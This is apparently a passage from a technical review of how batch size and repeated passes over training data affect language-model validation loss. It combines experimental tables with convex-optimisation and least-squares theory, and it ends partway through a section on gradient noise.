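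### Validation loss at each batch size

This table gives the best result at each batch size for the 1.5-billion-weight model. The update counts follow from the number of passes.

| Batch size | Learning rate | Weight decay | Passes | Updates (approx.) | Validation loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.0005 | 0.1 | 20 | 305,000 | 3.017 |
| 32 | 0.0005 | 0.3 | 20 | 153,000 | 3.001 |
| 64 | 0.001 | 0.3 | 20 | 76,000 | 2.977 |
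| 128 | 0.001 | 0.3 | 16 | 30,500 | 2.998 |
| 256 | 0.002 | 0.3 | 12 | 11,400 | 3.037 |
| 512 | 0.002 | 0.3 | 8 | 3,800 | 3.124 |

The validation loss is U-shaped, with its minimum at 64 sequences. The loss at batch 512 is 0.147 nats higher, which raises perplexity from about 19.6 to 22.7. Tuning did not restore the temperature at large batches: from batch 16 to batch 512 the best learning rate rose only fourfold, so the ratio of learning rate to batch size fell by a factor of eight. (Adam rescales each weight's step, so this ratio is a looser guide to the strength of the noise than it is for SGD.)

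The two smaller models also did best at 64.

| Batch size | 474M weights: passes | 474M weights: validation loss | 153M weights: passes | 153M weights: validation loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 32 | 3.113 | 88 | 3.350 |
| 64 | 32 | 3.093 | 112 | 3.332 |
| 128 | 40 | 3.101 | 72 | 3.341 |
| 256 | 32 | 3.102 | 48 | 3.360 |
| 512 | 24 | 3.136 | 40 | 3.416 |

For the 474-million-weight model, the curve is nearly flat around its minimum, with losses differing by less than 0.01 between batch sizes 64 and 256. At batch size 64, the smallest model stopped improving after 112 passes over the text, and the largest after 20. Lovelace and colleagues also found that larger models overfit faster on repeated text.

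Min compared the repeated runs with single-pass training on more text at a batch size of 1,024. Repeating one billion tokens matched a single pass over about 16 billion when the batch size was tuned, and about 8 billion when it was not.

The best batch size also depends on how much text there is. Min repeated the work with pools of 0.333 billion and 3 billion tokens, and the best batch size and number of passes both increased with pool size. In a power law fitted to twelve results, the best batch size grows as the 0.36 power of the pool size, so it is about 2.3 times larger for ten times the text. Twelve results are few, and the fit is typically off by a factor of about 1.3.

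After Min improved the training recipe for repeated text, the loss at batch size 512 was 0.084 above the loss at batch size 64, down from 0.147. Batch size 64 was still the best of the sizes from 64 to 512.

### Training curves

Min reports the largest model's validation loss for three batch sizes after each number of passes. Each entry has its own learning rate and weight decay and includes the final learning rate decay.

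| Passes | Batch 16 | Batch 64 | Batch 512 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.420 | 3.397 | 4.000 |
| 2 | 3.260 | 3.230 | 3.469 |
| 4 | 3.147 | 3.108 | 3.224 |
| 8 | 3.066 | 3.029 | 3.124 |
| 12 | 3.034 | 2.996 | 3.198 |
| 16 | 3.021 | 2.982 | – |
| 20 | 3.017 | 2.977 | – |

At batch 512, the validation loss falls until the eighth pass and is clearly higher by the twelfth. The training loss curve for batch 512 still ends lower than the one for batch 64, even though it covers 12 passes instead of 20 and about 5,700 updates instead of 76,000.

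Here the larger batch made fewer passes over the data and far fewer updates, yet it fitted the training text more closely and did worse on new text. This is evidence against the idea that large batches overfit only because they repeat the data more often. Extra repetition could explain the larger batch's higher test loss in the LSTM experiment at equal updates, where it always made more passes. Min thinks small-batch noise probably acts as regularisation. Weight decay may also play a part, since it had far fewer updates to shrink the weights at batch 512, although the search could have selected a stronger setting.

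The model trained at batch 16 overfits without its validation loss rising within 20 passes. Instead, the loss flattens out about 0.04 above the loss at batch 64. Repetition can't be the whole reason for that gap, because it was already 0.023 after the first pass, when no text had yet repeated. The gap had reached 0.039 after the fourth pass.

The left side of the U, where batches are smaller than 64, may come partly from the optimiser. Min kept the decay rates of AdamW's running averages the same at every batch size, and *Small Batch Size Training for Language Models* found that this can make training with small batches unstable. If that happened here, the best batch size could be smaller than 64 with better-adjusted decay rates. The right side doesn't depend on this problem.

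### The spread across data samples

To see how much of this could be chance, Min drew three separate samples of a billion tokens and repeated the runs of the largest model at four batch sizes.

| Batch size | Sample A | Sample B | Sample C | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 3.0005 | 3.0008 | 3.0009 | 0.0002 |
| 64 | 2.9771 | 2.9773 | 2.9759 | 0.0008 |
| 128 | 2.9984 | 2.9994 | 2.9963 | 0.0016 |
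| 256 | 3.0369 | 3.0429 | 3.0417 | 0.0032 |

Batch 64 had the lowest loss in all three samples, by about 0.02. The standard deviation across runs roughly doubles from batch 64 to 128 and again from 128 to 256, though an estimate from three runs is very rough. Batch 512 has no repeat runs.

Other sources of chance can be larger. Kim and colleagues trained the same 300-million-weight model five times on 200 million tokens, with different starting weights and data orders, and got a standard deviation of about 0.008. Their model and data were smaller than those in the sweep, so the figure may not apply to it. If it did, the 0.147 difference between batch sizes 64 and 512 would be far larger than this variation. The difference between 64 and 128 would be less certain, because it is a little under two standard deviations of the difference between two runs.

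### What the sweep implies at equal updates

The main comparison trains each batch size for as many passes over the text as are useful, so the number of updates is not fixed. It measures which batch size gives the lowest loss when training time is unlimited, whereas Smith and colleagues compared batch sizes at equal numbers of updates.

The sweep does contain some pairs of runs with equal updates, in which the larger batch made proportionally more passes.

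| Updates (approx.) | Smaller batch (passes) | Validation loss | Larger batch (passes) | Validation loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3,800 | 64 (1) | 3.397 | 512 (8) | 3.124 |
| 15,300 | 16 (1) | 3.420 | 64 (4) | 3.108 |
| 30,500 | 64 (8) | 3.029 | 128 (16) | 2.998 |
| 61,000 | 16 (4) | 3.147 | 64 (16) | 2.982 |

The larger batch does better in every pair because the smaller batch has not yet made enough passes over the text. Harm from the larger batch should appear when training continues after its validation loss begins to rise, but the sweep stops soon after that point.

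Batch 64 catches up with batch 512 somewhere between 5,700 and 15,300 updates. After 5,700 updates, batch 512 has already overfitted, to a loss of 3.198, but batch 64 has made only one and a half passes through the text and its loss is probably around 3.3. After 15,300 updates, batch 64 has reached 3.108, which is lower than the best loss batch 512 reached at any length in these runs. If batch 512 had continued that long, it would have made 32 passes, and its loss would very likely have been well above 3.108.

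### Batches of 512 and 1,024 at equal updates

In an appendix to the same work, Min ran batches of 512 and 1,024 for the same number of updates. These runs served as a baseline for an attempt to recover the benefits of small batches while training in parallel. They repacked the documents into new sequences on every pass, which delays overfitting, so their losses at batch 512 can't be compared directly with those in the sweep.

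| Updates | Batch 512: passes | Batch 512: validation loss | Batch 1,024: passes | Batch 1,024: validation loss | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,907 | 4 | 3.221 | 8 | 3.226 | +0.005 |
| 2,861 | 6 | 3.160 | 12 | 3.170 | +0.010 |
| 3,815 | 8 | 3.137 | 16 | 3.128 | −0.009 |
| 5,722 | 12 | 3.091 | 24 | 3.122 | +0.031 |

The first three differences are too small to mean much, and one of them has the opposite sign. Min did not repeat these runs on other data samples, so their spread has to be estimated from other runs. If each run had a spread of 0.003, as at batch 256, the difference between two runs would have a standard deviation of about 0.0045, and the first three differences would be one to two standard deviations from zero. If the spread kept doubling with the batch size, the standard deviation would be about 0.014, and all three differences would be well within one standard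 deviation of zero.

The last difference, 0.031, is seven standard deviations under the first assumption and about two under the second. With the run-to-run spread from Kim and colleagues, it would be a little under three. The difference is probably real, but it comes from one pair of runs.

The changes in loss from row to row make the last result more believable. Between 3,815 and 5,722 updates, the loss fell by 0.046 at batch 512 but by only 0.006 at batch 1,024, despite eight more passes over the text. One would expect this stall if the model had little useful left to learn from text it had already trained on 16 times.

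The table also gives no training losses, so it doesn't show whether the larger batch fitted the training text better. Its validation losses conflict with its accuracies on HellaSwag, a benchmark in which a model picks the most plausible continuation of a short passage. At 5,722 updates, the batch of 1,024 scored 43.2% and the batch of 512 scored 40.7%. However, Min warns that small models' accuracies on single benchmarks vary a lot between checkpoints, and the batch of 512 did better on a smoother measure, the probability the model gave to the right continuation.

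These runs are therefore weak evidence that larger batches raise test error at equal updates, much weaker than the experiments of Smith and colleagues. Both batch sizes are also many times larger than the best one. A direct test would run batches of 64, 512 and 4,096 for the same 76,000 updates. That would take 160 passes through the text at batch 512 and 1,280 at batch 4,096, which may be why the sweep does not include it.

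### Deadlines

Min also asked which batch size is best when training must finish by a certain time. Within limits, a larger batch takes about as long to compute as a smaller one if it is split across more GPUs (the processors that do the training). A deadline therefore roughly limits the number of updates, and the batch size determines how much text the model processes in those updates.

When training of the largest model was limited to about 8,000 updates, a large batch on 64 GPUs did better. With about 32,000 updates, a small batch on 16 GPUs reached a lower loss. The number of passes through the text explains most of this. In 8,000 updates, a batch of 64 makes about two passes through the billion tokens, while a batch of 512 makes about 17. In 32,000 updates, the batch of 64 makes more than eight passes, enough to bring its loss below the lowest that the batch of 512 reached in the original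 sweep. These results fit well with the sweep's crossover between 5,700 and 15,300 updates.

A deadline differs slightly from a fixed number of updates because a run may stop before the deadline, so a large batch doesn't have to keep training after it starts to overfit. When the small batch wins at a deadline of 32,000 updates, it beats the large batch at its best stopping point, which is a harder test than an equal-update comparison. The results show that more updates can make a smaller batch the better choice, but not how much worse the larger batch would do if it trained for all 32,000.

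Min extrapolated the fitted curves to a much larger model, with 70 billion weights and ten trillion unique tokens. They suggest a best batch size of 1,536 sequences and about 214 passes over the text, or 340 million updates, which would take about 22.6 years on 6,144 GPUs. The projection goes far beyond anything measured, and Min offers it only as an illustration. But if it is even roughly right, developers working at that scale to any realistic deadline would have to use a larger batch than the one with the lowest loss, or stop after far fewer passes.

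## Reusing the same training examples

Every clear case of harm from large batches so far has come from a network that went through its training set many times. In *Beyond Implicit Bias*, Vyas, Morwani and colleagues (2023) tested whether this repetition matters by comparing batch sizes at equal numbers of updates, both on a fixed training set and on a stream of examples that never repeats. In all three networks they tested, the larger batches ended up worse only on the fixed set.

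### Fresh data and reused data

When every batch contains fresh examples, the loss on the next batch, measured just before the update, is an unbiased estimate of the test loss, because the weights don't yet depend on those examples. A larger batch therefore can't lower this training loss while raising the test loss. It could still make both losses worse if the noise in small-batch updates leads to better weights, and only an experiment can rule that out.

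Vyas and colleagues trained a transformer language model and two convolutional image classifiers, each once on a large dataset and once on a small subset of it that they reused for many passes.

| Network | Large dataset | Reused subset | Optimiser | Learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2-small (124 million weights) | C4, a collection of web text | about 100 million tokens | Adam, no weight decay | 0.0006, constant |
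| ResNet-18 | CIFAR-5m, 5 million synthetic images in the style of CIFAR-10 | 50,000 images | SGD, momentum 0.9 | 0.025 |
| ConvNext-T | ImageNet | 128,000 images | AdamW | 0.0001, with decay |

With fresh data, larger batches did better on test data at every number of updates in all three networks. On the reused subsets, each run at first followed the fresh-data run with the same batch size, so the larger batches led early on. The larger batches then levelled off at a worse value, and the smaller batches overtook them. Each curve is the average of at least four runs.

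A larger batch gets through a training subset in fewer updates. With 2,048-token sequences, GPT-2-small gets through 100 million tokens in about 95 updates at a batch size of 512 sequences, and in about 760 at a batch size of 64. After that first pass, every update reuses text the model has already trained on.

The ImageNet experiment only approximates training on fresh data, because the network made ten passes over the full dataset with random changes to the images. The researchers also used the same learning rate at every batch size. Smith and colleagues had already tuned the learning rate and still found that large batches do harm on reused data, so the evidence for that harm doesn't depend on this experiment alone. But on fresh data, the small batches might have done better with a lower rate, so the size of the large batches' lead is less certain than the lead itself.

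Regularisation can help even when a network has unlimited new data and so nothing to overfit, which makes the fresh-data result less trivial than it might seem. Vyas and colleagues found that a small amount of weight decay lowered the test loss of ResNet-18 on fresh images, but small-batch noise did not. When they plotted the ResNet-18 results against the number of images processed instead of the number of updates, larger batches did worse on both fresh and reused data, as one would expect from runs with fewer updates.

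### Changing the batch size during a run

If small-batch noise steers a network towards a different kind of solution, a network trained with small batches for a while should keep some trace of it after the noise drops. Vyas and colleagues tested this on fresh data. They trained GPT-2-small with 64 sequences per batch for 2,880 updates, 60% of the run, then switched to 512 without changing the learning rate. The loss quickly fell sharply, then followed the curve of a network that had used 512 from the start, shifted to later updates. The small-batch network had been moving towards the same kind of solution, but had made less progress in the same number of updates.

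They also switched the batch size from 512 sequences to 64 after 960 updates. The loss jumped up immediately, then followed a shifted copy of the small-batch curve. ResNet-18 behaved the same way in both directions, except that its curves matched without a shift, and ConvNext-T gave similar results. Switching at other points in the GPT-2-small run produced the same pattern.

Two networks can have the same loss and still make different predictions, so the researchers also compared predictions, using the total variation distance. This is half the sum of the absolute differences between two lists of probabilities, averaged over test examples. It is 0 when the two networks' predictions are identical and 1 when they don't overlap at all. Shortly after a network switched from small to large batches, its predictions were about as far from those of a network trained with large batches throughout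 as the predictions of two such large-batch networks with different random starting weights were from each other. The predictions of a network that kept using small batches stayed further away.

This is good evidence that, with fresh data, the noise mostly slows these networks down. Vyas and colleagues note that in some toy problems noise does change where training ends up, for example by helping the weights escape a narrow valley. All their switching experiments use fresh data. For reused data, they rely on the finding that small-batch and large-batch runs end at different points, which their own subset experiments also show.

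### How strongly each example pulls on the weights

It is tempting to explain the harm on reused data by counting how often the network sees each example. In the LSTM experiment of Smith and colleagues, the model saw each sentence more often at larger batch sizes, and it seems natural that the extra repetition leads to memorising. But a batch gradient is an average, so in a batch of $B$ examples each one gets only $1/B$ of the weight. After $T$ updates on a training set of $N$ examples, one example has appeared $TB/N$ times, and each time its gradient moved the weights with a coefficient of $\epsilon/B$, where $\epsilon$ is the learning rate. The total is

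$$\frac{TB}{N}\times\frac{\epsilon}{B} = \frac{\epsilon T}{N}$$

and the batch size cancels. In the LSTM runs, a sentence appears 40 times with weight 1/64 at batch 64, and 160 times with weight 1/256 at batch 256. Both products are 0.625. With momentum the same holds for the effective learning rate.

With the number of updates and the learning rate fixed, a larger batch gives each training example the same total weight in the updates but splits that weight into more, smaller contributions. Smaller contributions are what we otherwise call lower gradient noise.

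With the same number of updates and the same learning rate, a larger batch uses each example more often but gives it proportionally less weight each time, so the example's total weight is unchanged. Its total effect can still differ, because its gradient shrinks as the network learns to predict it and depends on the network's parameters at each visit, which differ between batch sizes. If tuning gives the larger batch a higher learning rate, each example's total weight rises in proportion, and this could account for some extra fitting. With Adam, the totals are only roughly equal, because its rescaling of each step depends on the gradient noise.

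### A proof for least squares

For one kind of model we can work out what the batch size does to test loss exactly. Take a linear model that predicts $x\cdot w$ for an input $x$, and train it on the squared error $\ell_i(w)=\tfrac12(x_i\cdot w-y_i)^2$. The gradient for one example is linear in the weights:

$$\nabla\ell_i(w) = h_i w - c_i,\qquad h_i = x_i x_i^{\top},\qquad c_i = y_i x_i$$

Write $h_b$ and $c_b$ for the averages of $h_i$ and $c_i$ over a batch, and $H$ and $c$ for the averages over the whole training set. Let $w_t$ be the weights of a small-batch run and $u_t$ the weights of a full-batch run, in which every update uses the whole training set. Both start from the same point and use the same learning rate:

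$$w_{t+1} = w_t - \epsilon\,(h_b w_t - c_b),\qquad u_{t+1} = u_t - \epsilon\,(H u_t - c)$$

Suppose each update draws its batch at random from the training set, whatever the earlier batches were. Then $h_b$ is independent of $w_t$, and the average of $h_b w_t$ over all possible runs is $H\,\mathbb{E}[w_t]$. Taking averages in the first equation gives

$$\mathbb{E}[w_{t+1}] = \mathbb{E}[w_t] - \epsilon\,(H\,\mathbb{E}[w_t] - c)$$

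This is the full-batch rule, and the starting points are the same, so the average of the small-batch weights across runs equals the full-batch weights at every update, $\mathbb{E}[w_t]=u_t$. Individual runs scatter around that average.

The test loss $F$ is the average squared error on new examples, which is a convex function of the weights. For a convex function, the value at an average is never greater than the average of the values (Jensen's inequality), so

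$$F(u_t) = F(\mathbb{E}[w_t]) \le \mathbb{E}[F(w_t)]$$

With the same learning rate and number of updates, the full-batch test loss is never higher than the average test loss of small-batch runs. The small-batch average exceeds it by half the trace of $H_{\text{test}}C_t$, where $H_{\text{test}}$ is the average of $x x^{\top}$ on new data and $C_t$ is the covariance of the small-batch weights across runs.

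Suppose a model has one weight, starting at 0, and is trained on two examples with targets 1 and 3 at a learning rate of 0.5. Two full-batch updates take the weight to 1 and then 1.5. With batches of one example, there are four equally likely runs, which end at 0.75, 1.25, 1.75 and 2.25, and average 1.5. If the best weight for new data is 1, the full-batch test loss is 0.125 above the minimum. Two of the small-batch runs are only 0.031 above it, but the other two are much further above, and the average is 0.281. The difference between 0.281 and 0.125 is half the variance of the four final weights, and it doesn't depend on the best weight for new data.

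The same reasoning covers two batch sizes when neither is the full training set. If the program draws examples with replacement, the covariance follows

$$C_{t+1} = (I-\epsilon H)\,C_t\,(I-\epsilon H) + \frac{\epsilon^2}{B}\,S_t$$

where $S_t$ is a positive semidefinite matrix that can only grow when $C_t$ grows. A larger $B$ therefore gives a smaller covariance at every update, and a lower average test loss.

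The proof doesn't require fresh data, so in least squares, reusing examples can't by itself make larger batches worse. This remains true when the learning rate is tuned, because if larger batches do at least as well at every learning rate, they do at least as well at the best one. The proof also covers learning-rate schedules and momentum, because they keep the update linear in the weights.

In *Risk Bounds of Multi-Pass SGD for Least Squares in the Interpolation Regime*, Zou, Wu and colleagues (2022) published this decomposition for models with enough weights to fit the training set exactly. They call the extra term the fluctuation error. In their simulations with 256 weights and 128 examples, single-example SGD had a higher test loss than full-batch descent at both learning rates they tried. They also compared the two methods on $N$ training examples. If the variance of the data along its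 $i$th principal direction falls off as $1/i^2$, SGD needs about $\sqrt{N}$ times as many updates as full-batch descent to reach a similar test loss, but about $\sqrt{N}$ times fewer single-example gradients, up to logarithmic factors. With 10,000 examples, both factors are about 100.

The proof's conclusion can fail for two reasons. First, with shuffled passes, the next batch depends on which examples the current pass has already used, so the averages no longer match exactly, though this effect is probably small. The second reason, the shape of the loss, is much more important. Suppose the loss in one weight is $w^4/4$, with gradient $w^3$, and the weight is $u+s$ in half of the runs and $u-s$ in the other half. The average gradient is $u^3+3us^2$, which is larger than the gradient $u^3$ at the average weight, so the scatter between runs changes how the average weight moves.

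A neural network's loss isn't quadratic in its weights, even when the network trains on squared error, because a network with two layers multiplies weights from one layer by weights from the other. The pattern Smith and colleagues found requires either a loss that isn't quadratic or batches that depart from random sampling enough to matter.

### Convex losses with kinks

For some convex losses that aren't quadratic, the full batch can do worse on test data than small batches at the same number of updates. Amir, Koren and Livni (2021) proved this in *SGD Generalizes Better Than GD (And Regularization Doesn't Help)*. They assumed that the loss on each example is convex and has a bounded slope, but may have kinks, as the absolute value does at zero. The weights stay within a ball of radius 1, and there are far more weights than training examples, which are drawn independently from one source.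 Each method returns the average of the weights it visited.

Suppose we want a test loss within $\delta$ of the best possible. A classical result is that SGD with one example per update, a single pass over $n$ examples, and a learning rate of about $1/\sqrt n$ reaches a test loss within about $1/\sqrt n$ of the best. Getting within $\delta$ therefore takes on the order of $1/\delta^2$ examples and the same number of updates.

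For full-batch descent with learning rate $\epsilon$ and $T$ updates, Amir and colleagues constructed problems where the distance from the best test loss is at least of the order of

$$\min\left\{\epsilon\sqrt{T} + \frac{1}{\epsilon T},\; 1\right\}$$

The first term is the error from overfitting, and the second is the usual error from stopping too soon. To make both smaller than $\delta$, we need $\epsilon\le\delta/\sqrt T$ and $\epsilon T\ge 1/\delta$. Together these require $\delta\sqrt T\ge 1/\delta$, or $T\ge 1/\delta^4$. At the smallest such $T$, the learning rate is about $\delta^3$. An earlier upper bound shows that this many updates is also enough.

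For $\delta=0.1$, leaving out constants, the two methods compare as follows.

| | One-pass SGD | Full-batch descent |
|---|---|---|
| Training examples | 100 | 100 |
| Learning rate | 0.1 | 0.001 |
| Updates | 100 | 10,000 |
| Single-example gradients | 100 | 1,000,000 |

Suppose full-batch descent gets only the 100 updates that SGD needs. At SGD's learning rate of 0.1, the overfitting term is $0.1\times\sqrt{100}=1$, the worst value the bound can give. The best learning rate for 100 updates is about 0.03, which makes each term about 0.3, compared with 0.1 for SGD. This is a convex version of the finding by Smith and colleagues, with equal updates and a tuned learning rate.

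The numbers illustrate the scaling but are not guaranteed at this size. The theorem's constants limit the overfitting it can guarantee to 1/48 of a unit of loss, or about 0.02, well below the target of 0.1. The theorem guarantees the separation only for much smaller $\delta$.

The construction shows an effect that a full batch can have and fresh single examples can't. Each example carries a random string of zeros and ones, with one entry per weight. Moving a weight away from zero doesn't change the loss on examples where that weight's entry is 0, but raises it on examples where the entry is 1. If there are enough weights, some of them will have a 0 in all $n$ training strings by chance. Moving those weights doesn't raise the training loss, but it raises the loss on half of all new examples.

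Each example's loss also contains a very small linear term, which pulls slightly on the weights with a 0 and pulls the other way, $2n$ times as hard, on the weights with a 1. Averaged over the training set, the pull keeps its first direction only for weights that have a 0 in every string, so the first full-batch gradient singles out the misleading weights. A term with a kink then turns this small difference into full-sized steps, and each update moves one more misleading weight by $\epsilon$. After $T$ updates the weights have moved a distance of $\epsilon\sqrt T$, and the test loss has risen by about half that. In a single pass of SGD, each gradient comes from an example that hasn't yet affected the weights, so they can't have drifted in directions that happen not to raise the loss on that example.

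The original proof requires at least $T\cdot 2^{n+5}$ weights for $n$ examples and $T$ updates, which is about $4\times10^{33}$ when both are 100. Later work reduced the requirement to a multiple of $n$, a condition many real networks meet.

Amir, Carmon and colleagues (2021), in *Never Go Full Batch (in Stochastic Convex Optimization)*, extended the result to every method that uses the training set only through its full-batch gradient and loss. This includes methods with momentum, adaptive step sizes, data-independent regularisers and data-independent noise. In the worst case, they need on the order of $n^2$ updates to match what SGD achieves in $n$. The result for noise is consistent with experiments on neural networks, where plain Gaussian noise failed for Shallue and colleagues but noise made from single-example gradients helped Hoffer and colleagues. The theorem assumes convex losses,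 so this agreement is only suggestive.

Kale, Sekhari and Sridharan (2021), in *SGD*, point out that this separation depends on the number of updates, since full-batch descent reaches the same test loss from the same $n$ examples if it gets $n^2$ updates. They also found problems with a stronger separation, where full-batch descent can't get closer than about $n^{-5/12}$ to the best test loss with any learning rate or number of updates, while SGD gets to $n^{-1/2}$. The two powers are close and the bound also has a logarithmic factor, so the difference would show only with an enormous number of examples. These problems are also stranger, because only the average loss has to be convex, not the loss on each example.

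### What a second pass can do to single-example SGD

In these theorems, SGD makes one pass over the data while full-batch descent reuses its examples from the second update onwards, so the comparison changes both batch size and reuse. *Rapid Overfitting of Multi-Pass Stochastic Gradient Descent in Stochastic Convex Optimization* (Vansover-Hager, Koren and Livni, 2025) separates the two by continuing SGD, one example at a time, into a second pass.

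At a learning rate of $1/\sqrt n$, which is ideal for one pass, a second pass can raise the test loss from near the best possible to a constant amount above it. From the end of the second pass onwards, the worst-case gap is of order $1/(\epsilon T)+\epsilon\sqrt T$, capped at a constant. This matches the full-batch bound. In the example with 100 training examples and a learning rate of 0.1, the overfitting term $\epsilon\sqrt T$ is about 1.4 after 200 updates, so it has already reached the cap.

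The proof is similar to the previous one. By the end of the first pass, the weights can hold a record of every training example, and later gradients can push them in a direction that adds no loss on those examples but does add loss on new ones. The result holds for any order of the data in each pass. If the program draws examples at random with replacement, the harm can begin after about $n\log n$ updates, when it has probably drawn every example at least once. Roughly 50,000 weights are enough for 100 examples.

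So in the worst convex problems, reusing examples causes the harm, and batch size matters mainly because it determines when reuse begins. Training with batches of $B$ examples runs out of fresh data after $N/B$ updates. But this doesn't explain the tables of Smith and colleagues. All of their runs, with small and large batches, went well past the second pass, where the bound is the same for every batch size, so it doesn't predict that batch 64 should beat batch 256.

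Reusing examples can help in convex problems too. Kale and colleagues describe a version of SGD that makes several passes over the data and uses held-out data to choose among its results. In the worst case it does no worse than a single pass, and on some problems it does much better.

### Smooth losses

The separation between SGD and full-batch descent depends on kinks. Zhang, Teng and Zhang (2023), in *Lower Generalization Bounds for GD and SGD in Smooth Stochastic Convex Optimization*, studied convex losses that are smooth, meaning that the gradient can't change faster than at some fixed rate as the weights move. There the worst-case distance from the best test loss is of the order of

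$$\frac{1}{\epsilon T} + \frac{\epsilon T}{n}$$

for full-batch descent and for SGD with single examples alike. With 100 examples, a learning rate of 0.1 and 100 updates, each term is 0.1, so the hundredfold penalty in the number of updates disappears. Small batches could still have an advantage on particular problems, but not of the kind in the theorems with kinks.

The second term is the total pull of one example from the counting argument, and a one-weight problem shows how it turns into test loss. Let the loss on an example be $\tfrac{\lambda}{2}w^2+zw$, where $z$ is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal chance. The best weight for new data is 0. In a training set of $n$ examples, the average of $z$ is typically about $1/\sqrt n$ away from 0, which moves the weight by about $\epsilon/\sqrt n$ in the same direction at every update. If the curvature $\lambda$ is as low as $1/(\epsilon T)$, it hardly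 slows the weight, which drifts to about $\epsilon T/\sqrt n$. The test loss, $\tfrac12\lambda w^2$, is then of order $\epsilon T/n$. Small batches make the path noisier but don't change the drift, because the average gradient is the same at every batch size.

Overfitting is weaker when a single setting of the weights minimizes the loss on every example, as is roughly true of a large network that can fit its training set perfectly. The bound is then $1/(\epsilon T)+1/n+\epsilon T/n^2$, again for both methods, as long as $\epsilon T$ is below about $n$. Beyond that point, Zhang and colleagues' lower bound stops growing with training time, and they conjecture that longer training does no harm. None of these theorems cover neural networks, because their losses aren't convex. Many networks also have kinks, from units that output zero for any negative input.

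### A theory of training over many passes

The convex theorems describe worst cases. Yang, Miao and Bordelon (2026), in *A Scaling Theory of Multi-Epoch Pretraining*, instead worked out how training and test loss typically change over many passes in a model simple enough to solve. The model computes a large set of fixed random combinations of its inputs and learns only how to weigh them, by minimizing the squared error. The training program splits the $N$ examples into $N/B$ batches once and goes through them in the same order in every pass.

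Let $r$ be the remaining error, meaning the difference between the target's coefficients and those the model has learned so far. Write $G_j$ for the covariance matrix of the inputs in batch $j$, and $Q$ for a fixed matrix that describes how the trainable weights act on the inputs. When the training labels contain no noise, the update on batch $j$ is

$$r \leftarrow (I-\epsilon\,Q\,G_j)\,r$$

With $J=N/B$ batches, one pass multiplies the error by

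$$U = (I-\epsilon Q G_{J})\cdots(I-\epsilon Q G_{2})(I-\epsilon Q G_{1})$$

and since the order never changes, $k$ passes multiply the starting error by $U^k$.

During the first pass, $r$ doesn't depend on $G_j$ when batch $j$ arrives, so the training loss on the batch is a fair estimate of the test loss. By the second visit, $r$ depends on $G_j$ through the first. The model has reduced its error specifically in the directions that this batch measures, so its loss on the batch is lower than on a new one. Yang and colleagues therefore track how the errors at any two updates correlate, and how a small disturbance at one update affects the errors at later ones. In the part of their equations that comes from the limited data, two updates in different passes interact only if they use the same batch. Each earlier visit contributes feedback of strength $\epsilon/B$. The number of earlier visits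 grows in proportion to $B$, so the batch size cancels to a first approximation, as it did in the counting argument.

The theory also estimates when reuse starts to matter. It assumes that the variance of the inputs along the $k$-th principal direction falls off as $k^{-b}$, with $b$ greater than 1. The model learns a direction once the effective training time, $\epsilon T$, reaches about the inverse of its variance, or $k^b$. By $\epsilon T\approx N^b$, it has learned about as many directions as there are examples. If it also has about as many weights as examples, its test loss then gains a term that grows as the square root of the training time. Before this point, repeated examples are nearly as good as new ones. The computation needed to reach it is the number of weights times the training time, or about $N^{b+1}$. With $b=2$, doubling the data multiplies the training time needed by four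 and the computation by eight.

The theory explains why validation loss eventually rises, but it explains much less about why large batches are worse. If each update drew its batch at random, the proof for least squares would apply, and larger batches could only help at equal updates and learning rates. Going through the examples in a fixed order probably doesn't change this much. In simulations with half as many weights as examples, Yang and colleagues found that small batches did better at a fixed amount of computation, but the advantage narrowed when they chose the learning rate separately for each batch size. Smaller batches allow more updates per pass, so each pass provides more effective training time unless the learning rate is raised for larger batches to compensate.

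### Where the validation loss turns upwards

Yang and colleagues compared the theory with results from transformers trained with repeated passes over small samples of FineWeb, a collection of filtered web text. Every run used AdamW with batches of 64 sequences of 2,048 tokens, so the results show the effect of repetition at only one batch size. Training loss fell throughout, while validation loss fell and then rose.

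| What they varied | From | To | Passes at the minimum | Updates at the minimum (approx.) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training text, for a model with 85 million weights | 10 million tokens | 100 million tokens | 14, falling to 9 | 1,100, rising to 6,900 |
| Model size, on 100 million tokens | 11 million weights | 680 million weights | 21, falling to 6 | 16,000, falling to 4,600 |

The number of passes changed only slightly as the text grew tenfold, but larger models stopped benefiting from more passes much earlier. The smallest model in the lower row had about one weight for every nine tokens, and the largest nearly seven weights per token. These runs had a constant learning rate and no weight decay. The longest text allowed only about 11 passes, so its minimum at 9 is close to the end of the run. Min, who retuned the weight decay and learning rate for each amount of text, found that more text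 allowed more passes. The difference in tuning may explain the disagreement.

Averaging several models gives a clue to why validation loss rises after its minimum. When Yang and colleagues trained models independently on the same text and averaged their outputs, the minimum came later and the loss rose less afterward. The average of four models with 85 million weights each had a validation loss 0.16 nats per token below that of one model twice as wide, which takes the same compute to train. In the theory, the growing part of the test loss comes from errors that differ from one model to the next, and averaging $E$ models divides that part by $E$. The transformers roughly followed this rule, whether or not the models saw the text in the same order. In runs on 20 million tokens, the part of the loss that averaging can remove barely changed over the first 1,000 updates, but had grown about tenfold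 by the fortieth pass.

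## Gradient noise and the limit on the learning rate

Repetition alone doesn't explain why a large batch would do worse on test data than a small one after the same number of updates. Smith and colleagues attribute the difference to gradient noise, arguing that the noise from small batches helps a network generalise and that beyond some batch size no usable learning rate can restore that noise.

### Drift and random kicks

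Take a single weight, and let $G$ be its gradient over the whole training set and $\sigma$ the standard deviation of its gradient from one example to the next. With batch size $B$ and learning rate $\epsilon$, one update changes the weight by

$$\Delta w = -\epsilon G - \frac{\epsilon\,\sigma}{\sqrt B}\,z$$

where $z$ is a random number with mean 0 and variance 1. The first term is a steady drift downhill, and the second is a random kick. With the temperature written as $\tau = \epsilon/B$, the factor $\epsilon/\sqrt B$ equals $\sqrt{\epsilon\tau}$, and the update becomes

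$$\Delta w = -\epsilon G - \sqrt{\epsilon\tau}\,\sigma z$$

Next, add up $k$ updates in a row. If the weights move so little in that time that $G$ and $\sigma$ hardly change, the drifts simply add. The kicks are independent, so their variances add, and the total kick is $\sqrt k$ times as large as one:

$$\Delta w_{k\ \text{updates}} = -k\epsilon\, G - \sqrt{k\epsilon\,\tau}\,\sigma z'$$

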